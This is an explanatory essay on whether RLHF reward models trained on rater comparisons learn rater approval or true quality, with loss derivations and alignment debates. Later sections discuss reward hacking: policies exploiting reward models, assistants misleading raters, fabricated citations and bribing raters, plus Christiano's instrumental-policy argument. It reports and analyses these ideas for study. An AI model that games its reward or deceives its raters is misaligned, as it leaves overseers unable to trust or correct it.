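# Whether a reward model trained on rater judgments can track anything beyond rater approval

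## What is a reward model, and what does it learn from?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an output, such as a question and a chatbot's answer, and returns a single number, the reward. Developers train it on judgments of earlier outputs, then use its scores to train a language model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it is now a standard way to turn a raw language model into an assistant. Researchers disagree about what the reward measures.

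Reward models exist because many tasks have no formula for success. A short program can check a sum, but nobody has one that checks whether a summary is good, so the developer has to ask people. People are too slow to judge every output produced in training. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a language model to summarise, and the training ran through two million outputs. Their reward model learned from about 60,000 human comparisons and judged outputs where people did not.

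### From comparisons to a score

A reward model learns from choices between outputs. A rater, who may be a crowd worker, an expert, a user or another AI system, looks at two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers ask for comparisons because people are bad at grading on an absolute scale. Ziegler and colleagues found early on that their raters could not give consistent fine-grained scores. Lambert gives a typical pair in *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF, where the prompt asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. The rater prefers an output explaining that air molecules scatter the shorter, blue wavelengths of sunlight more than the longer ones to an output saying that light interacts with the atmosphere "and stuff".

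A reward model is trained on the prompt, the two outputs and which output the rater preferred. Some developers also have their raters mark how much better the preferred output is, but Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* that almost everyone then reduces the mark to "chosen" and "rejected". The training data doesn't show whether the rater went by accuracy, tone or length.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early AI assistant. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine outputs for each prompt, and a ranking of nine outputs yields 36 pairs. The reward model's training set covered some 33,000 prompts. OpenAI gave the contractors pages of instructions and asked them to work out what the user had wanted and to consider truthfulness and possible harm, but two contractors looking at the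 same pair still agreed only about 73% of the time.

The network that learns from these choices does not start from nothing. Developers take a language model that has already learned to predict the next word across a vast body of text, and remove its last layer, the one that turns the model's internal state into probabilities for the next word. In its place they put a *scalar head*, a single linear layer that reduces the internal state to one number. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey, write this as

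r(x, y) = η · φ(x, y)

where x is the prompt, y the output, φ(x, y) the list of numbers that the network computes on reading both (4,096 of them in one common model with seven billion parameters), and η the weights of the head. The head starts out random. Everything beneath it starts out with whatever the text corpus put there, including a good deal of factual knowledge that no rater supplied. Training on the comparisons then adjusts the head and the rest of the network together.

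To fit a score to choices, one needs an assumption about how the two are related. Nearly all reward models use the one that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. For outputs A and B to the same prompt,

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give even odds, and the further A's score rises above B's, the closer the probability comes to 1. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), the work that introduced the method for agents in simulated environments, compares this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings gives the chance that one player beats the other. The training loss for a single comparison is

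loss = −ln sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

which is small when the chosen output scores well above the rejected one and large when the order is wrong. Training lowers the average of this quantity over all the comparisons.

Suppose that 70% of raters prefer A to B, and let d be the gap r(A) − r(B). The average loss on this pair is −0.7 ln sigmoid(d) − 0.3 ln sigmoid(−d), which is lowest when sigmoid(d) = 0.7, or d = ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. If 90% preferred A, the fitted gap would be ln 9, or about 2.2. The loss depends only on the gap, so scores of 0.85 and 0 fit the 70% preference as well as scores of 100.85 and 100. Developers can therefore add a constant to every score, and Ouyang and colleagues chose the constant so that answers written by their contractors averaged zero.

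In practice the network almost never learns from a figure like 70%. Ziegler and colleagues sent only 5% of their queries to several raters, to measure agreement. The network mostly gets single choices on thousands of different pairs, and the gap it assigns to a new pair depends on what it has learned from all of them. The formula also overstates how reliable raters are, since it implies that they hardly ever make mistakes when the gap is wide. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* corrected for this by assuming that a rater has some fixed chance of error however obvious the choice. This accounts for slips that could happen on any pair, but not for mistakes that raters predictably make on a particular kind of output.

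Some reward models have no scalar head. *RRC* (2026), a paper on training with reward models, divides the mainstream designs into discriminative models, which have a scalar head, and generative models, which keep the word-predicting layer. A generative reward model receives instructions, the prompt and two outputs, then writes an evaluation that ends with a verdict such as "A" or "B". Developers can convert the verdict to a number by taking the logarithm of the probability the model gives it, as *Reward Auditor* (2025) explains. One advantage of the generative design is that a person can read the evaluation, whereas the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists the opacity of the single score among the weaknesses of the scalar design. The dispute over what the reward measures applies to both kinds, because a verdict of "A" can be based on A's merits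 or on a prediction of what raters would say.

### Training against the score

The language model that developers train to produce high-scoring outputs is called the *policy*. The policy writes an output in response to a prompt, the reward model scores the output, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (often proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) adjusts the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely. This cycle repeats many thousands of times with other prompts.

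Left to itself this process goes wrong, so developers subtract a penalty from the reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here π(y|x) is the probability the policy now gives the output, π₀(y|x) is the probability it gave before this stage of training, and β scales the penalty. The penalty is 2.3β for an output that has become ten times as likely and zero for one whose probability hasn't changed. The average of the logarithm over the policy's outputs is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two versions of the model, hence the name *KL penalty*. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) gives two reasons for the penalty. It stops the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output, and it keeps the policy's outputs similar to those the reward model trained on, where its scores are most trustworthy.

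In the same work, researchers trained a series of policies under different penalties and had raters compare the resulting summaries with reference summaries. Weaker penalties allowed more optimisation. A little optimisation improved the summaries, but with more, the raters liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually high scores went with summaries that the raters liked less. The reward model had failed to predict its own raters' judgments on outputs unlike any in its training data. A reward model that predicted those judgments perfectly would not have this problem, but it could still go wrong in another way.

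### Approval, quality and the cases where they part

Papers describe the reward either as a prediction of what raters prefer or as a measure of response quality, often without noting the difference. Ouyang and colleagues trained their network "to predict which model output our labelers would prefer" and added that their procedure fits the assistant to the stated preferences of a particular group of people. Liu and colleagues use the same formula but describe the reward as an unobserved measure of response quality, with the comparisons as noisy evidence of it. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, likewise says that reward models assess the quality of outputs.

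An example shows how the two descriptions differ. Someone asks who the first woman to win a Nobel Prize was, and for which prize. Output A is a graceful paragraph about Marie Curie, her years in a leaky shed in Paris, and the chemistry prize she won in 1903. Output B reads "Marie Curie, physics, 1903." B is right, because Curie didn't win the chemistry prize until 1911. But the mistake in A is easy to miss and A is much more pleasant to read, so 70% of raters might choose it without looking anything up.

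*Rater approval* is the judgment the raters would actually give, mistakes included. Here it favours A, and a score fitted to it puts A ahead by the 0.85 worked out above. *Latent quality* is the property the raters were trying to judge, which their choices reflect only imperfectly. In this case the property is correctness, which favours B. A pair like this one, where raters would prefer the worse output, is a *conflict case*.

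A score *tracks* a property if it keeps varying with that property even when other properties that usually accompany it do not. For instance, longer answers are often more complete. A score that still rises when someone pads an answer with empty sentences tracks length, while a score that rises only when the added text contributes information tracks completeness.

A reward model that reproduces rater approval exactly and one that reproduces correctness would agree on every pair where the raters choose correctly. Both would rank the proper explanation of the blue sky first, for example. They would disagree on the Curie pair, where the raters prefer the wrong answer. We can therefore distinguish the two models only by testing them on conflict cases like this one. These pairs must also be new to the model, because it may have learned the raters' choices on pairs it trained on.

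The accuracy figures that developers usually report are therefore not much help. In a test by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices of raters who had supplied their training data and 69.6% of the choices of raters who had not. The small gap is good evidence that the models had learned more than the habits of a few individuals. Some of the remaining mismatches, roughly 30% of choices, will be the model's errors, and others could be pairs that the rater judged wrongly and the model scored correctly. Telling them apart requires checking the outputs against something other than the raters' choices.

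A reward model can also fail to match either rater approval or quality. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, raters made small edits that improved summaries. When an edit also shortened the summary, other people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. The model favoured longer summaries more than people did, even though the shorter ones were better.

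Cases where approval and truth conflict may be rare in an ordinary sample of outputs, but training can make them more common because the policy drifts towards whatever scores highest. If the score follows approval, a confident detail that no rater will check scores as well as a true one and is often easier to produce. The KL penalty doesn't distinguish good gains from bad ones, because it depends only on how far the policy has moved.

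Something similar happened to Ziegler and colleagues. They had told their raters to mark down inaccurate summaries but had said nothing against copying, and the policy learned to copy whole sentences from the source. Copying is a safe way to be accurate, and the researchers suspected that some raters were using it as a quick test of accuracy. The raters preferred the results to summaries written by people. A year later, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reported that the raters had considered the summaries good, while the researchers had considered them fairly poor. The researchers' opinion is also a judgment, so strictly this example shows a disagreement between two groups. The Curie pair is a clearer example because the historical record can settle it.

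One view is that a reward model can only predict what its raters would approve of, because its training data record only approval. It will therefore rank a graceful wrong answer above a plain correct one wherever the raters would. Another view is that the training loss does not fix what a network learns, so a reward model may come to track the quality that the raters were trying to judge. It could then rank the plain correct answer first even where most raters would not.

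## Is there anything beyond approval for a reward model to track?

Both views assume that quality is different from approval. This is clearly true for the Curie pair, since the date of a prize doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of an answer. But reward models also score jokes and condolence letters, where it is harder to say what raters could get wrong. If raters can't be wrong about such outputs, a reward model that predicts their approval captures everything there is to the outputs' quality.

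### Where raters can be wrong

Anyone can test a program that is supposed to sort a list of names by running it, and if it crashes, every rater who approved of it was wrong. A claim about the safe dose of a drug is harder to check, but a thousand raters could still agree on the wrong figure, because whether a dose is safe depends on its effect on the body.

But an answer to a medical question usually contains more than claims. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, imagine a user who feels tired and has trouble concentrating. A good answer would be accurate about the possible causes, refer the user to a doctor and avoid causing alarm, but an answer can do well on one of these aims and badly on another. Two raters with the same medical knowledge can prefer different answers because they rank the aims differently, and it isn't obvious that either has made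 a mistake.

Judging a summary involves both kinds of question. Whether it contains claims that aren't in the source is a factual question, but which points are important depends on what the reader needs the summary for. A lawyer and a journalist may want different summaries of the same court ruling.

A reward model that scores jokes has little to track besides approval. A rater can be wrong about whether other people will laugh, but if everyone who hears the joke finds it funny, no further fact could show that it isn't. A critic who still calls the joke too easy is appealing to the approval of more discerning people.

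An offensive remark is like the joke in that whether a word offends depends on the attitudes of the people who hear it. But one rater can easily be wrong about those attitudes. They may not know, for instance, that a harmless-sounding word is a slur in another country.

In a *matter of fact*, all the raters could approve of an output and be wrong, whereas in a *matter of taste*, the approval of the relevant people is what makes the output good. The amount of disagreement is a poor guide to whether a question is one of fact or taste. Correctness ought to be the most factual item on a rating form. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that in HelpSteer2, a public dataset in which several people rated the same outputs, the highest and lowest correctness ratings were at least two points apart in 42% of cases. The raters may have lacked knowledge or time, or understood "correct" differently,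 but none of these would make correctness a matter of taste.

### What the raters are for

Whether a rater can be wrong also depends on why the developer asked for their judgment. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that raters might have, called extension, evidence and authority.

Under the *extension* model, raters stand in for the system's designers, who don't have time to judge every case themselves. A good rater answers as the designers would, and the designers can overrule any answer they dislike. Coyne classes InstructGPT as an example of this model. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning the system to their own preferences as researchers, and they tended to turn away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

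Under this model, the designers' judgment is what lies beyond rater approval. In the early summarisation work, raters liked summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor. If the raters' job was to extend the researchers' judgment, they got it wrong, and a reward model whose scores matched the researchers' judgment would have improved on its training data. It would still be tracking approval, but the researchers' rather than the raters'. Coyne allows for an exception when the designers themselves want raters to follow an independent standard, such as the truth.

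The *evidence* model treats raters more like witnesses, whose judgments give the developer a reason to believe something and can be reliable or unreliable. Coyne separates evidence about facts (is this dose correct?) from evidence about a community's beliefs or preferences (would people here find this offensive?). Knowledgeable raters are best for checking the dose, while judging offensiveness requires a representative sample or people who are good at judging the community's attitudes. In both cases there is something beyond the raters' approval, either the fact itself or the attitudes of a much larger group.

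How Coyne classifies real projects is sometimes arguable. He describes a 2022 Anthropic project as treating rater judgments as evidence, partly because its team hoped for the "wisdom of the crowd". But the team also let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, which sounds at least as much like letting them decide.

In the *authority* model, the developer lets the raters decide as a group, and their judgments count because of who they are, whether or not they match any independent standard. Coyne doesn't think a single rater has this authority. In his view, the group has to be a random or representative sample of the public, and the developer has to agree to let it decide. He gives the example of *jury learning*, a 2022 method that models each rater separately and lets the developer choose which people determine the result, and in what proportions.

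Under the authority model, a reward model can't find a better answer than the representative group's verdict, and if it "corrected" the group, it would be overriding people who had the right to decide. This only holds for the group that has the authority. About 40 contractors screened by a company for agreement with its staff are not a sample of the public, so a reward model could predict their judgments perfectly and still get the public's verdict wrong. Coyne also limits the group's authority by requiring its verdict on harm to be a reasonable view of harm, so a panel couldn't decide that "harmful" means "longer than 200 words".

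Coyne suggests choosing among the models question by question. On drug doses, raters' judgments should serve as evidence about the facts, and on offensiveness, as evidence about the community. Extension mostly suits a chatbot's tone, because a company may decide how its own product talks. His hardest example is whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. Who won is a fact, but Coyne argues that the public should decide whether the chatbot takes a stance.

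The same rater choices can count as errors or as decisions, depending on what we take the raters' role to be. Buyl and colleagues had GPT-4o, a language model, judge which output each of 21 principles, such as avoiding racism and rejecting cruelty, favoured in two public datasets of human comparisons concerned with safety. When every principle that favoured either output favoured the same one, human raters still chose the other in 28.9% of pairs in one dataset and 14.4% in the other. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which is fair if the raters' job was to apply the principles. If the raters had authority, their choices stand and the list of principles needs revising. We can't determine from the figures which description is right. The figures may also overstate the conflict, since the principles came from a different project and GPT-4o may have misapplied some of them.

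Developers seldom say which job they have in mind. OpenAI instructed raters to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that a rater could take this to mean company policy, community standards or the rater's own opinion. Research papers are often no clearer. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 frequently cited papers on aligning AI with human values. They found that 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values and that 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values. The second figure is approximate, because pairs of readers agreed on that question only about 75% of the time. Values are also a broader subject than the quality of an answer. Still, treating what people choose as identical to what they care about rules out asking whether they chose well.

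### From a first verdict to the truth

Even when everyone agrees that there is a fact to get right, several possible targets lie between one person's snap judgment and the truth. The Curie pair and a pair of jokes show how these targets differ.

| Target | The Curie pair | A pair of jokes |
|---|---|---|
| One rater's verdict | A or B, depending on the rater | Either joke, depending on the rater |
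| The typical verdict | A, which 70% of raters choose | The joke that most raters prefer |
| The verdict after reflection with full information | B | Possibly still divided |
| Correctness | B | Does not apply |

Even one rater's verdict may not reflect a stable preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions on which they had no opinion. In a 1964 study, people who answered the same political questions at different times gave answers that were barely correlated. Other people form a preference only when someone asks, and the wording or order of the options can change it. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters often have stable preferences when one output is clearly better, but they worry more about judgments of harm or political neutrality. When they removed the least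 consistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. So the typical verdict can depend a good deal on whose answers the developer keeps, and for some prompts there may be little approval for a reward model to predict.

*Idealised approval is* the judgment that raters would give after careful reflection with full information. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a rater may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Most such raters would presumably withdraw their approval if someone showed them the error. A reward model that gave the answer a low score would then match the raters' idealised approval rather than the approval they actually gave.

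Some evidence suggests that raters' considered verdicts differ from their first ones. For *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), a test of reward models on long research reports, three PhD-level raters ranked the reports independently and then discussed their rankings. Agreement rose from 63% to about 85%, so at least some of them must have changed their minds. They may not have moved towards the truth, since people also give way to whoever argues most confidently.

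Idealised approval has problems as a general definition of quality. For factual questions, the result depends on what "full information" includes. If it includes the right answer, idealised approval is just correctness under another name. If it includes only the evidence available at the time, approval and correctness can differ, as they did when learned physicians approved of bloodletting. Informed raters also prefer the right answer to the Curie question because it is right, so their preference isn't what makes it right. In other cases, reflection can destroy what the raters were judging. Most jokes stop being funny when carefully explained, so the first reaction to a joke may be the one that counts.

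Idealised approval fits intermediate cases best, such as the tone of a condolence letter or the choice of what to put in a summary. In these cases raters can overlook things and regret their choices, although nothing outside human judgment settles which choice is right. A reward model that tracked the raters' considered view would go beyond the approval in its data, but it would still not be tracking a fact independent of approval.

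### When several ratings are reasonable

Some questions have more than one good answer, so reflection doesn't produce a single verdict. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this *rating indeterminacy*. It arises when a rater lacks context, such as who is speaking to whom, or when the instructions don't fully define a word like "toxic". A single rater may then consider both "yes" and "no" reasonable. Factual questions can also be indeterminate if they have several readings.

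Most rating forms don't let raters say that more than one option is reasonable. Raters must pick one, which Guerdan and colleagues call a forced choice, in contrast to a *response set*, which is all the options the rater considers reasonable. They prove that one can work out the response sets from the forced choices only if the task is fully specified, for example if it has a "maybe" option and tells raters to pick it whenever both answers are reasonable. Preference datasets rarely offer an equivalent.

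Suppose that 70% of raters choose joke A over joke B. It could be that 70% find A funnier and 30% find B funnier. It could also be that 40% find A funnier, while the other 60% think either choice is reasonable and pick at random, so half of them choose A and nobody thinks B is better. A reward model fitted to these choices learns the same gap in reward in both cases, and would learn it from the Curie pair too, where the 70% are mistaken, because the percentage alone doesn't distinguish a difference in taste from indifference or error.

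This affects how to read tests that compare an AI system's ratings with people's. In one of Guerdan and colleagues' tests, on toxic comments, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was the AI judge that agreed best with forced human choices. Measured against response sets, it was 30% less consistent with human decisions than Mistral Small, which had come second to last on the usual measure. The researchers had to estimate the response sets for this dataset, so the size of the gap depends on their assumptions. But some apparent agreement with human judgment can be agreement about how to break ties.

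Indeterminacy is probably common. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) sorted the disagreements in human preference data into ten categories and traced most of them to causes such as underspecified tasks and differences in response style. They also found that standard Bradley–Terry reward models don't account for this kind of divergence. If a prompt doesn't indicate whether the user wants a short or a long answer, a rater who picks the long one hasn't made an error that a better judge would correct.

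### When the question has an answer

To test whether a reward model tracks something beyond approval, developers have to specify whose approval they mean and which other property the model might track. They also have to test each property separately, because a single reward mixes accuracy with tone, length and other properties. Coyne proposes that developers collect separate judgments of each property, using whichever of his three models suits it, but he leaves open how to weigh the results against one another.

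The raters must also be capable of being wrong about the property. They can be wrong about whether a program runs or a dose is safe, and a handful of raters can be wrong about what offends a whole community. But if the only standard for a joke is whether these raters laugh, they can't be wrong about it, so there are no conflict cases to test.

Finally, the test needs a standard other than the raters' original choices, such as running the program or looking up the prize. For idealised approval, the closest standard is what the raters choose after being given sources and plenty of time. The test should leave out pairs where well-informed people consider either choice reasonable, because a reward model can't be wrong about those.

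## Does the training objective make predicted approval the target?

People who think a reward model can only predict approval usually say that it never trained on anything else. The full argument has four steps.

1. The training labels record which outputs raters approved of.
2. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the loss is lowest when the gap between two scores equals the log-odds that a rater prefers one output to the other.
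3. A trained reward model tracks whatever minimises its loss.
4. So a trained reward model tracks rater approval.

Step 1 is hard to dispute because the labels come only from the raters, even though raters sometimes click the wrong button and record an opinion they don't hold.

Step 2 extends the earlier calculation for a 70% preference to any share p of raters who prefer output A to output B. With d again standing for the gap r(A) − r(B), the average loss on the pair is

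L(d) = −p ln sigmoid(d) − (1 − p) ln sigmoid(−d)

The derivative of ln sigmoid(d) is 1 − sigmoid(d), and the derivative of ln sigmoid(−d) is −sigmoid(d). The slope of the loss is therefore

L′(d) = −p [1 − sigmoid(d)] + (1 − p) sigmoid(d) = sigmoid(d) − p

The slope is negative when sigmoid(d) is below p and positive when it is above p, so the loss has a single minimum, where sigmoid(d) = p. Solving for d gives d = ln [p / (1 − p)], the log-odds of approval. The full training loss is an average over pairs, so a network whose gap equalled the log-odds for every pair would have the lowest possible loss. Statisticians call this solution the *population minimiser* because it is the best fit to all the comparisons raters might make, not just the sample a developer collected.

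The loss calculation doesn't include correctness. On the Curie pair, the average loss is lowest, at 0.61, when the reward model scores the graceful wrong answer 0.85 above the right one. If it scored the right answer higher by the same margin, the average loss would be 0.95. So, on average, comparisons like this one train the reward model to score the wrong answer higher.

A single score per output can't match every pattern of preferences, so step 2 needs a small correction. If 70% of raters prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, the two score gaps add up, and the formula implies that 84% prefer A to C. If only 60% do, no set of scores fits all three pairs, and the loss is lowest at a compromise between them. All three percentages measure rater approval, so the compromise gives no reason to expect the model to track quality.

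### Who makes the argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a well-known version of this argument in item 20 of *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. Raters make *systematic errors*, which recur on predictable kinds of output, so collecting more ratings doesn't average them out. Yudkowsky concludes that "the best predictive explanation for human answers is one that predicts the systematic errors". A system that learned the ratings perfectly would learn the errors too, and he thinks that a powerful AI that perfectly maximised what it had learned would kill the people who gave the ratings.

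Item 20 supports the first two steps. Yudkowsky describes it as a fact about the environment, not the system being trained, and the fatal outcome depends on the system learning and maximising the ratings perfectly. He doesn't think training produces such a system. In item 16 of the same list, he argues that training hard on an exact loss function doesn't give an AI that function as a goal it will keep pursuing in new conditions. His evidence is that evolution selected humans for spreading their genes, yet humans invented contraception. Although item 16 is about goals rather than scores, in it he rejects the same kind of inference as the one in step 3.

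Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called the reward model "just a vibe check" that gives high scores to the responses human raters seem to like (quoted in Willison 2024). In the post, *RLHF is just barely RL*, he imagines training a program to play Go this way. Developers would show people perhaps 100,000 pairs of board positions, ask which they liked better, and train a reward model to match their answers. The program would then learn to reach positions that people find appealing rather than to win.

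Karpathy thinks a second problem is much worse, and it counts against step 4. Policies learn to produce outputs that no rater would like but that the reward model scores very highly. His example is an assistant that responds to many prompts with "The the the the the the". On outputs like that, the reward model tracks neither quality nor approval. So his "vibe check" describes only how reward models treat fairly ordinary outputs. He also suggests that a strong enough reward model could detect when an assistant is making things up, which would require the reward model to draw on its own knowledge.

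### What the loss leaves open

Step 3 moves from a fact about the loss to a claim about a particular trained network. The population minimiser is defined over every comparison that raters might make, while a real reward model trains on tens or hundreds of thousands of comparisons, nearly all with a single recorded choice. On such a sample, predicting approval doesn't give the lowest loss. If one rater compared A with B and chose A, the loss −ln sigmoid(d) keeps falling as d, A's lead over B, grows. A network would therefore get the lowest loss by memorising every choice, including the raters' slips, and giving the chosen output an enormous lead each time. Such a network could score new outputs in any way.

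Developers stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, because they want scores that carry over to new outputs. So the minimum can't fully explain the reward model they end up with.

The loss also depends only on the scores of outputs in the training data. If the raters always had the relevant facts and chose correctly, the data would contain no cases where correctness and approval conflict, so the loss would not favor scoring outputs for correctness over scoring them for approval.

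Something else must determine which of them the network learns. One influence is pretraining, which determines what the network can compute before it is trained on any comparisons. Another is the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the network in many small steps and tends to find some solutions more readily than others. Researchers call these tendencies *inductive biases*. The one they discuss most is a preference for simple solutions, which needn't favour quality. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* presents the case that a bias towards simplicity helps a network keep acting intelligently in new situations, but does less to keep it acting in line with human values.

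Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, bases an objection to Yudkowsky's list on this gap. On his website, TurnTrout, he argues that a loss function isn't the kind of thing that can be a goal. It supplies adjustments to a network, and he compares it to a chisel. A dog trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may start by giving it a treat for lifting its front paws, but it would be a mistake to infer from the treats that the trainer cares about lifted paws. Turner adds that the pessimists also have something left to explain, since nobody knows how to make a deep network care about either reward data or human values. He thinks what a network comes to care about depends on details such as which abstractions it learned in pretraining.

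Turner is writing about AI agents and what they come to value, and his objection is weaker against reward models. Developers train a reward model to fit raters' choices, so it is reasonable to call approval the target, as statisticians do with the values a regression is fitted to. But the rest of his point still applies, because fitting a target on some cases doesn't determine what a network will compute on others.

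### Two ways to predict a rater

Paul Christiano, lead author of *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, described two such possibilities in a 2015 essay, "Two Kinds of Generalization". Zack M. Davis's *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024) revived the discussion. Christiano imagines two systems that have learned to label videos from human examples. One predicts which label a person would choose. The other relates videos to descriptions directly, roughly as a person's brain does. On ordinary videos they give the same labels. But suppose a video shows only a written offer of $100 to anyone who labels it an apple. The first system may well label it an apple, because a person might take the money. The second has no reason to, because the video shows no apple and the offer has no bearing on how it matches videos to descriptions.

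The same contrast gives two hypotheses about reward models. Under *rater simulation*, a reward model predicts what a rater would notice and believe, and scores the output accordingly. Under the *biased quality estimate* hypothesis, it assesses the output itself without modeling the rater, but the training data has distorted some of its weights. A rater simulation would rank the graceful Curie answer first because few raters know when she won the chemistry prize. A biased quality estimate might also rank it first, because training gave too much weight to graceful prose.

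Whether a learner more easily finds a system that reasons about people or one that reasons as they do may depend on what counts as simple for it. According to Christiano, searching for short computer programs would tend to find the first, while searching for small circuits would tend to find the second. A plausible explanation is that a short program can run for as long as it takes to simulate, in detail, a person looking at a video. A small circuit can do only a limited amount of computation, and recognising an apple takes less computation than modelling someone who is recognising an apple.

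A reward model with a scalar head does a fixed amount of computation for a given length of text, which makes it more like a circuit. A generative reward model that writes a long evaluation before scoring can use more computation to predict what a rater would think. The comparison to a circuit is only an analogy, and reward models may already have learned to model people during pretraining.

That last possibility is central to Christiano's *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021), which applies the problem to an AI that answers questions. Its developers train it on questions that people can answer reliably and hope that it will also answer harder ones. Christiano calls the behaviour they want the *intended policy*, where a policy is a way of answering: the AI reports honestly what it has worked out. Under the *instrumental policy*, it gives whatever answer gets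 a low loss, for example the answer a human would have given. Both policies do well on the training questions, but their answers differ on questions that people couldn't have answered on their own.

Christiano gave two reasons why training might produce the instrumental policy. First, if the human answers contain predictable errors, an AI that reproduces them gets a lower loss than an honest one. Second, if the AI already has to predict people for other purposes, it can reuse that machinery, whereas honest answers may need new machinery to translate its internal picture of the world into human language. He thought some method might overcome both problems, but he didn't claim to have found one.

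Both reasons carry over to reward models, though the one about machinery is less clear-cut. Pretraining text includes plenty of reviews, complaints and arguments about what makes an answer good, which help to predict approval. But it also contains many facts, in the form people write them. A reward model that compares "chemistry, 1903" with what it has learned about Curie doesn't need much translation, and it has to produce only one number. The translation problem is more serious when an output concerns something nobody has written about.

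### Do errors in the data settle the matter?

Davis wrote *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* as a dialogue between Simplicia, who is hopeful about current methods, and Doomimir, who expects them to end in disaster. Davis continued the argument as Simplicia in the comments, where John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied as Doomimir. Wentworth noted that he wouldn't necessarily say everything he wrote in that role himself.

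Simplicia's case rests on pretraining, which gives a language model most of its abilities. RLHF, limited by the KL penalty, only adjusts the model somewhat. She thinks the resulting model reasons the way people do, rather than reasoning about its raters. When Davis asked GPT-4 how an AI could get good ratings, it listed eight strategies, and the seventh was offering incentives for mislabelling. But Simplicia thinks explaining bribery on request, as many people have done on the internet, is very different from using it. She expects some flattery of raters but no bribes or threats. She also cites experiments in which networks learned to classify images correctly from labels that were mostly wrong.

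Doomimir replies that a capable learner would find rater errors easy to predict. Obviously, someone might label a picture an apple if offered $100, and internet training data contains a lot about how people respond to money. Pretraining should therefore make raters easier to exploit. He says assistants don't threaten their raters because threats and empty promises don't work very well, while misleading people does.

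Doomimir uses the bribe to illustrate more ordinary mistakes by raters. Suppose most people believe something false about a medicine. The language model has trained on papers by experts who know better, but the raters haven't read them and prefer the false answer, so training teaches the model to give it. Similarly, if nobody has time to check citations, answers full of detailed references get good ratings whether or not the references exist. He adds that evaluating the model with more human ratings won't reveal either problem.

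Doomimir is right that pretraining offers no automatic protection. Knowledge of the medicine and knowledge of what people believe about it both come from the same text, and the comparisons favour the second whenever the two conflict. On the Curie pair, ranking the right answer first adds 0.34 to the average loss. If one comparison in a hundred resembled that pair, a reward model that ranked them all correctly would have an overall loss about 0.003 higher than one that followed the raters. The difference is small, but it always favours following the raters, and a network can reduce its loss if it finds a feature that the mistaken choices share.

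This still doesn't show that the network will simulate its raters, because any model that reproduces their mistakes can achieve a lower loss. Suppose a reward model adds 1 point if an answer is correct and 1.85 points if it is gracefully written. It then scores the graceful wrong answer 0.85 points above the plain right one, which is exactly the gap that minimises the loss on the Curie pair. This reward model is a biased estimate of quality and contains no information about what raters know. It would still score a correct answer above an equally graceful wrong one.

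The two hypotheses make different predictions when the mistake changes. Suppose the graceful answer said Curie won the prize for literature. Almost every rater would notice and choose the plain answer, and a rater simulation would predict this. The simple scoring rule would still put the graceful answer ahead by 0.85. Now suppose two graceful answers differ only in an obscure date. Raters would split about evenly, so a rater simulation would give the answers nearly equal scores, while the simple rule would favour the correct one by a full point.

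Enough comparisons of either kind in the training data would penalise the simple rule and push the network towards something that distinguishes obvious mistakes from obscure ones. If there are few, both hypotheses fit the data about equally well. Conflict cases in the data are therefore good evidence that a reward model won't track quality alone, but much weaker evidence that it tracks approval alone.

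### Having a concept, scoring by it and pursuing it

In Tyre and Wentworth's *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (2023), Wentworth gives his own argument for Yudkowsky's item 20. Eli Tyre asks why a slightly wrong reward model would be catastrophic. He imagines giving a powerful AI a trillion examples of situations that he would call happy, such as picnics, camping trips and reading on a rainy day, along with many unhappy ones. He suggests that these might be enough to specify every aspect of happiness that matters.

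Wentworth agrees that the AI would probably acquire a concept of happiness much like ours, and thinks it could do so without labelled examples, but he doubts that it would aim at happiness. The AI would also learn how the ratings are produced, and "in any cases where the two differ during training" it would get more reward by pursuing high ratings than by pursuing happiness. Tyre asks whether all-knowing raters would solve the problem. Wentworth says they roughly would, but that if ratings and happiness matched perfectly in training, the data wouldn't determine which one became the AI's goal, and the outcome would depend on other factors such as simplicity.

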